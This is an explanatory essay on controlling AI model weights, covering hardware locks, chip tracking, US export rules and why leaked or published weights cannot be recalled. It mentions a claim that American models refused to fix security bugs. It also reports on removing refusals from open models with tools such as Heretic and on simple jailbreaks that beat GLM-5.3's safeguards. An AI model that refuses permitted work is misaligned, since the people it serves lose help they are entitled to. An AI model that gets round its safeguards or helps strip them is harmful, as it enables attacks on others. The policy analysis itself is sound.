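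The chip then decrypts the weights inside its trusted execution environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that processors with this feature encrypt data again whenever it leaves the processor, so anyone who has broken into the server sees only scrambled data. Users can still query the model, but they never handle the weights.

On smaller devices, the protected part of the processor can be too slow to run a whole model. *Amulet* (2025) decrypts the weights in the protected part, disguises them mathematically and sends them to the faster, unprotected part for computation. The results come back disguised, and the protected part restores them. The security of the weights therefore depends on the disguise as well as the hardware.

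To make the model expire, the server would grant the key for a limited time, say 30 days. After that, the approved software would delete the key and request it again. If the server didn't send it, the model would stop working on that machine. The server can't delete the key remotely, so expiry depends on the software deleting it and on a clock that the owner can't turn back.

A stored missile has no power to run a clock, but a data centre has constant power and a network connection. Phones and laptops are harder to control this way because they aren't always online, which is partly why Amulet prepares its weights on the user's device. A developer who required monthly renewal would have to cut off anyone who had been offline for more than a month.

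### What a locked model could prevent

Encrypting a model's weights withholds the data the model needs to work. Tarr recommended the same approach for missile locks. A thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights cannot fine-tune the model without the key.

The legitimate customer can't remove the safeguards either. The approved software would include a filter that screens requests and answers. Removing it would change the software's fingerprint, and the server would then withhold the key.

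Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this "controlled deployment" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They argue it would let developers offer powerful models in countries they don't fully trust. It would also give users there more privacy than a cloud service, because their questions would never leave their building.

An encrypted model is in practice closer to a closed model that runs on the customer's premises than to an open one, although *OML* (2024) presents encrypted distribution as a way to combine open access with control by the owner. Users cannot inspect or alter the model, so researchers who study the weights and companies that fine-tune them would need the developer's permission.

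Some designs lock only part of a model. ADALOC, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), keeps selected weights inside the trusted execution environment, so a leaked copy of the rest is of little use. The paper leaves large language models to future work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites two similar efforts as evidence that current hardware can protect weights. One of them, DistilLock, runs a locked model on the user's device as a "teacher" for a second model, without revealing the teacher's weights. This is useful for customers, but it also shows that a locked model can pass on some of its ability through its answers alone.

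### One decrypted copy defeats the lock

Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some trusted execution environments. A customer who runs a locked model on its own premises always has that access. The lock is therefore likely to work better against a remote hacker than against the machine's owner, but if the model is meant for wide distribution, the owner may be the person the lock has to stop.

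Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights can share them as freely as a model stripped of its refusals. Refusing to renew the key would not stop people from using those copies, because decrypted weights don't need a key. A developer can lower the risk of extraction by approving fewer machines, but it would then have fewer customers.

Encryption also can't protect weights that are already public. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 or gpt-oss has a file that needs no key. A locked model would have to be clearly better than the unlocked ones before many users accepted its restrictions, and users who wanted to avoid them could keep using the unlocked models.

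The chips needed to lock models to hardware are on sale, but most published locks for downloadable models are still research designs. In August 2026, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* described tying licensed weights to a single device as novel, as far as its authors knew, though Tessera had proposed a similar scheme four months earlier. The idea is probably not yet in common use if specialists can overlap like this.

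### Chips that stop without a licence

Petrie and colleagues propose a much more ambitious lock, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned their report. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that goes in or out. It could report on how someone uses the chip, or block uses that break a set of rules. The design is flexible because software updates can change the rules.

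If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of all secret keys, much as Protego was supposed to do in a missile. The chip could also destroy itself by blowing many microscopic fuses.

A FlexHEG chip could require a current licence for certain work, such as any computation above a set size. Its guarantee processor might also have to install an update every three months, and would block the chip if it missed one. A chip stolen at a random moment would run for about six more weeks on average.

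Some of this is possible with simpler equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing two narrower measures alongside FlexHEG, offline licensing and the "fixed set". Under offline licensing, a chip is licensed for a set amount of work and then needs a new licence. In a fixed set, chips can work together at full speed only within a group chosen in advance. A smuggler could still use a few chips from such a group but couldn't easily combine hundreds from different sources into a supercomputer.

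Chip locks are best suited to preventing large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks or months. They could also support locks on models. A FlexHEG chip could block the export of a model trained on it unless the model was encrypted for other approved chips. Petrie and colleagues see this as the one way their system might control powerful models even after many people were using them. It would work only for models kept on such chips from the start.

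The guarantee processor can't detect what someone intends to do with a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the person plans to fix the flaws or attack the system.

### Chips already sold

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they think early versions might be less secure and expect it to take several years. Chips sold before then won't have it.

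A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers adding some functions to existing chips through extra hardware or changes to their firmware, the basic software that runs a device. Operators could also fit tamper-evident seals and cameras. These measures need the owner's cooperation, which a government might get from a large cloud company but not from a smuggler.

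Petrie and colleagues accept that some people might stockpile chips without the lock or use graphics cards made for games. They suggest that intelligence agencies, with help from AI, could find such stockpiles in time. Agencies might plausibly find a warehouse full of servers, but they probably wouldn't find a few machines in an office.

Old chips lose value faster than old missiles. A ten-year-old chip is of little use for training a leading model. If every new chip had a lock, older chips without one would gradually matter less for the most demanding work, but they would still run the models that people had already downloaded.

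### Checking where a chip is

The simplest location check is a "ping". A computer at a known place, the landmark, sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. The landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer, as long as the key is still inside the chip.

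The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, 32 kilometres adds only a fifth of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. This is accurate enough to tell a data centre in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but might not be enough to tell it from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

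Location checks suit chips much better than missiles, because a data centre can repeat checks throughout the day and wait an hour if one fails. In a FlexHEG system, a chip would stop working if it couldn't confirm it was near an approved landmark.

However, a location check does not prevent remote use. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in China rents it over the internet.

### Small models need very little hardware

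A chip lock only matters if people need the locked chips. To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in working memory, and the space they need is easy to calculate:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \;=\; \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often compress models to 4 bits per weight, usually with a small loss of quality. At that size, 8 billion weights take about 4 gigabytes, and a trillion take about 500. The table compares these with two models from earlier sections and with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

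| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or an ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss (larger version) | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures cover only the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and it needs more if it serves many users at once.

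No chip control that governments are considering would cover models that fit on a laptop, which include most of the models on which researchers have tested tamper resistance. Running Kimi K3 requires expensive equipment that a supplier could track or lock, but some ordinary servers have over a terabyte of memory and can run a very large model slowly without AI chips. Slow answers might be good enough for a small group with one question, though they would frustrate a company with thousands of customers.

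Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG, like other controls on computing power, could govern only "the most compute-intensive frontier of AI development". That frontier moves, and if small models keep improving, abilities that need a rack of chips today will later run on hardware that nobody licenses.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that can report roughly where its chips are. It announced the software in December 2025, mainly as a way to keep data centres running well. Customers chose whether to install it, and it monitored things like temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia stressed that the software could not change how a chip works and that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off chips even if it discovered they were in China.

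The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, also checks whether chips are genuine. According to Nvidia, a chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values, daily or on request. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not given a start date.

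The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia runs in its own cloud. The requirement should make it harder for a neocloud to resell chips quietly, since missing chips would stop reporting. But someone who has already smuggled a chip can leave the software off, and the chip will work just as well. Fleet Intelligence therefore traces chips without controlling their use, somewhat like the radio tags that the OSCE suggests for missiles.

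### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The US Congress may soon require some kind of chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion.

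The bill defines a mechanism broadly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of pings. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that nothing requires the inspections to be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The objection seems sound, because the bill mentions only "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

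Like the Wassenaar promise on missile locks, the bill is limited to what is technically possible. It would require checks "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. Unlike the missile agreement, it sets a deadline and names a department to enforce it. It doesn't require chips to stop working after they are diverted.

Chip makers, like some missile experts, have questioned whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology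 Review Reports* (2026).

They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account, at least for approximate location. Whether tracking can prevent smuggling is a separate question, which Nvidia had declined to answer when Reuters asked.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills on their way into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Another of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales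 of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills had become law as of 5 December.

### The rule on renting chips remotely

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the remote use that location checks miss. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026).

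*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent is from one of these places also count. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

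"Significant" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A customer could rent eight, enough to hold the weights of a trillion-weight model, and reach only about 1 per cent of the threshold. The rule could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model or serve millions of users, but it does little to stop a small group from misusing a model someone else has published.

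The rule depends on what exporters know and what customers tell them, not on a control built into the chip, so it has some of the weaknesses of end-use certificates for missiles.

The November 2026 rule also removed requirements that Petrie and colleagues, in their FlexHEG proposal, had expected to create demand for secure hardware. These requirements were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025 and which covered some model weights as well as chips. It would have required certain foreign data centres to protect the weights of controlled models, even against employees with physical access. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the export category for weights. US policy has since focused on where chips are and who rents them, with less pressure on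 companies to lock the models themselves.

### Privacy and the risk of sabotage

A guarantee processor would have access to everything that enters or leaves the chip, including trade secrets and personal data. Petrie and colleagues say it would keep this information inside the sealed enclosure and release only general statements, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. They also want the whole design to be public, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. Nvidia makes a similar case for Fleet Intelligence, whose software on the customer's machines is open for inspection and collects only technical data. Even this data can reveal how many chips a company has and how busy they are, which a competitor might find useful.

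Sabotage is harder to rule out. A chip that can disable itself is a tempting target for an enemy, especially if hospitals and banks come to depend on it. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

That answers the fear of a sudden shutdown, but a slow one is still possible. If every chip needs an update every three months, whoever issues the updates can shut down all the chips within that time by withholding the next one. Petrie and colleagues propose that several states share control over changes to the rules, which would make a hostile change less likely. If those states also had to approve every security update, a quarrel between them could leave a serious flaw unrepaired.

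### Foreign buyers and the power to set the rules

Foreign governments have the same reason to distrust these chips as importers have to distrust a missile whose seller controls the codes. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Petrie and colleagues hope to win such governments over by letting them verify the chips themselves. The governments' experts could review the design, then take apart a random sample of chips to check that they match it. Inspectors would also watch the factories. Petrie and colleagues admit that other countries couldn't fully trust the first generation, because no foreign inspectors would have watched its production.

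A country that can make its own chips could also leave the system by making them without the lock. Petrie and colleagues modelled when this would be worthwhile. They found that an agreement could hold if cheating brought no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race for dominance, a race carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

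A simple calculation gives nearly the same limits. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, then cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the cheater roughly breaks even. A government that thought AI was less dangerous, or wanted victory more, would have a reason to leave.

If no major state left, the system would give whoever set the rules great power over everyone else. Petrie and colleagues concede that it would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no government could use the chips for its own political ends. They would also consider a version that only verifies and never blocks. They argue that this version would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance.

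The second argument is weaker than the first. A state may already be able to watch its citizens, but cheaper and more reliable monitoring would let it watch more of them. Requiring several states to agree also doesn't protect people whose governments all want the same restriction.

Gomes supports hardware controls but wants explicit safeguards against their use for domestic repression, and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee them. Gomes also warns against simply restricting access to open-weight models. Most of the world's computing power is in a few countries, and for much of the Global South, open-weight models are among the most realistic ways to have AI that no foreign company can switch off. A locked model that needed a key from a server abroad would take away that independence, even if it ran on a local machine.

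## Withdrawing an AI model after its weights are public

A missile buy-back works because the seller no longer has the missile afterwards. Someone who sells or deletes a copy of a model's weights may still have another, and no inspector can rule that out. Missiles have serial numbers, but copies of a model file are identical and nobody keeps a list of them. No government or developer is known to have tried to buy weights back, and it is unclear what doing so would achieve.

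A developer or website can still remove the copies it controls. Three well-known models show how little that achieves.

### Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents. In a torrent, people who have a file send pieces of it to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down.

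On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named one project and alleged that most copies of it also infringed copyright, so GitHub applied the complaint to the project and all its copies, 403 in total. But the project was only a script for downloading the weights, which were stored elsewhere. Meta could put pressure on GitHub, but not on the thousands of anonymous people sharing the weights by torrent.

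In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask what Meta had done to track the model's spread. They concluded that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers took down their demonstration shortly after release because of its false and troubling answers, but anyone with the leaked weights could still build something similar.

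Meta itself made the leak less important in July 2023, when it published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 came back under another name

Runway, an American company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford confirmed that LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which the model's training data came, contained more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that websites stop distributing, where feasible, models based on version 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

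In late August 2024 Runway deleted the model's official page on Hugging Face, along with the pages for its other models. It gave no public reason, so the link to the Stanford finding is a guess. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but other users soon uploaded a copy to the same site, and most people only had to change the address in their software.

The model's licence irrevocably let anyone redistribute it, so Runway could not make the kind of copyright claim against the mirror that Meta had made over LLaMA. Hugging Face could have deleted the mirror but left it up. Neither company could reach the copies on private computers or other people's many adapted versions.

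### Moonshot had eleven days to change its mind about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Before 27 July, the company could still have kept the model closed.

American officials made their first threats during those eleven days. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions within hours. Moonshot still published the weights five days later.

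By early September the administration was reportedly also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what American firms may supply to it, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

None of these measures would recall the file. Stout points out that an Entity List designation doesn't stop an American from downloading a public model. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and the main US sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Courts used that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Sharma also doubts that a true download ban would be lawful, and notes that Congress has so far only restricted what the government buys and uses. The latest annual defence bill,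 for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

Liability for hosts would probably be the most effective measure, because it targets companies that American courts can reach. It could remove K3 from American websites and clouds, but not from foreign ones or from anyone's own disk. Moonshot also has some influence over hosts, because K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, but that clause is of little use against someone who runs the model privately.

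### Thousands of models with their refusals removed

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These are models that someone has altered to remove their refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but that count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures don't prove that the number was still rising.

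Heretic is a free tool that automatically removes safeguards from open models. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. These are Weidmann's own figures, and the number of users must be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person can download many versions and automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly.

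Removing a model's safeguards takes little time or skill. Weidmann claimed to have removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that Financial Times reporters did the same to a Llama model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. A start-up, Abliteration AI, makes money from stripped models. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) notes that these models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse.

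### Evidence of misuse in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence of harm involves images and video. In the first half of 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, verified 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts thought offenders were making them by retraining freely available models. Retraining can give a model an ability it didn't have before, so these cases involve more than removing a model's refusals.

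Evidence about language models stripped of their safeguards is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. Neither report shows that an attack or a fraud followed, or how much the model helped.

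A serious incident seems most likely to involve hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, succeeded in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking.

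Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as weakening the case for a ban on open models. It is some evidence against the worst predictions, since a wave of major attacks would have been hard to miss. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Investigators may find the break-in without learning which model the attacker used. Misuse of closed models is easier to document because the company can read the requests.

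### What hosting sites and cloud companies can do

A hosting site can delete a model, suspend the uploader, hide the model from searches or make users identify themselves before downloading it. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could access after accepting conditions on a form, and was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only the first model.

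A rule about what a model is designed for depends heavily on how the uploader describes the model. Two stripped models can have much the same abilities, but only the one advertised for attacks clearly breaks the rule. GitHub similarly bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because of its educational value.

Removal can still reduce casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering stripped models to everyone. Tools like Heretic narrow this difference for models that run on a home computer. For a very large model, a ready-made stripped version saves an attacker more work.

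Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them quickly. A company that sells access to a model it hosts can screen requests or close an account, just as the developer of a closed model can. One that rents out machines usually doesn't look at what its customers run, and many customers pay for that privacy. Neither can stop someone who uses their own hardware or a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate.

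Pressure on one site encourages people to keep copies elsewhere. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, the Heretic project deleted its stripped versions of Meta's Llama models after Meta sent it a legal notice in 2026. It also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and began work on ways to distribute models without relying on any one provider. Removing a model from Hugging Face also does little to stop downloads in China, where the site is blocked.

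Others are building archives before anything disappears. LibreAGI, a members-only torrent site, offered 33 items on 30 November 2026, 23 of them stripped models. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) reports that members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that the site has only one copy of. All the original pages the site lists were still up on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive was only a precaution.

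A torrent works only while somebody is sharing the whole file, so Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* goes too far in promising copies that nobody can take down. Most of the popular models on the site's home page had between one and nine people sharing them, and a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model had just one. An obscure or very large model could therefore disappear from public view, but no one could be sure it was gone for good, since anyone with a private copy could upload it again.

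### Weights keep working, but defences can improve

Unlike missiles, model weights don't corrode or run out of battery. The disks that store them can fail, but a fresh copy is exactly as good as the original. Users can confirm this by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints, an assurance that buyers of smuggled missiles don't have. PyTorchKR found that all 33 items in the LibreAGI catalogue matched the originals on Hugging Face.

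An old model can still become less dangerous as its targets become more secure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once the owners fix those flaws and users install the updates, an attacker with a similar model has to find others. Hospitals and small companies that update slowly will stay exposed longer.

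This helps much less with other kinds of misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now primitive, but it can still produce an abusive image of a real person, and no software update protects the victim. Biological knowledge doesn't go out of date quickly. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of DNA orders, which would make it harder to act on dangerous knowledge, whichever model it came from.

Old models can also improve. People can train them further or connect them to better tools, so tests at release may underestimate what a model can do two years later.

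### Staged and tiered release

A developer fully controls a model's weights only until it publishes them. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected testers, then publishes the weights if nothing alarming turns up.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

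Two weeks is long enough to find some problems but hardly long enough for the rest of the world to fix them. Defenders had much more time in the five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its report on GLM-5.3. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, so Z.ai also gave up the copyright claims that Meta still uses against stripped models.

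Under a tiered system, the rules would depend on how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Government institutes would set the thresholds and the tests, and developers might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that specific safety claims are true. Weights for the most advanced models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

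Meta's release of LLaMA was similar to that last tier and shows its risk. Every approved researcher received a complete copy, and a single leak made the weights public. If 1,000 people each independently have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. It would be safer to give verified users access to a model on the developer's servers, an option the two senators raised with Meta in 2023. Researchers could still study the model, but only in the ways the developer allowed.

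The rules would also have to apply to every leading developer. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people build biological or chemical weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that Özcan and colleagues describe as more capable on general tests. General scores don't measure weapons risk, but the example shows how a less careful competitor can undo the effect of one company's caution. The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release, partly because developers can't easily monitor open models afterwards.

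### The case against restricting open models

Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways they can't examine a closed one. Even the senators who criticised Meta accepted that this helps people find and fix flaws, and that open models make it harder for a few companies to dominate. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it easy to remove a model's refusals, told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host models altered in this way.

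Defenders sometimes need an open model too. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that after an AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. It advises other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to work on. Developers of closed models could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, but a company under attack can't wait long for approval.

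Stout argues that a ban would mainly protect a few American firms from competition. Stout would instead have companies police access to their own models, because they can see accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests. That could make distillation harder and slow down the next Kimi. It would not affect a model that people have already downloaded, because no company sees how they use it.

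Poorer countries can run an open model on their own machines and keep it. Southeast Asian developers have built regional models on both American and Chinese ones to avoid depending on either country. Sharma cautions that the weights alone don't make a country independent, since it still needs chips, cloud services and the next release. In 2025, Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

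Restrictions in one country may also just move users to another supplier. If American companies stopped publishing weights, developers in Africa or Asia could use Chinese models, which are already the best open ones. This is a good argument against a ban by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks for testing, or against rules that both the United States and China adopt.

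### Possible Chinese controls and the case for cooperation

In early September 2026, Sharma wrote that China was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its labs' most advanced models. Such controls could not recall Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, so they would affect only later models.

If Beijing checked each of those models before publication, it could still keep the weights private by refusing approval. But a government that can hold back a model for safety can also do so to gain an advantage over rivals, and countries that rely on Chinese models would have little say in the decision.

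Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, think open weights are a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. After the two presidents met in Beijing in 2026, they proposed in The Wire China a technical working group to share concerns and good practice. The group could later develop common standards for high-risk open models and agree on capabilities that neither country's developers should release.

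Both governments want open models to thrive, and a disaster involving one open model could turn the public against all of them. Both have also begun testing open models. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models, and a think tank close to the Chinese government has assessed 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

Loke and Casper add that open models make agreements easier to verify, because either side can download the other's models and test them without trusting anyone. But that only works after publication, when it is too late to keep the weights private if a model fails. To prevent a dangerous release, the two countries would have to let each other's testers examine models beforehand, which requires much of the trust that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.
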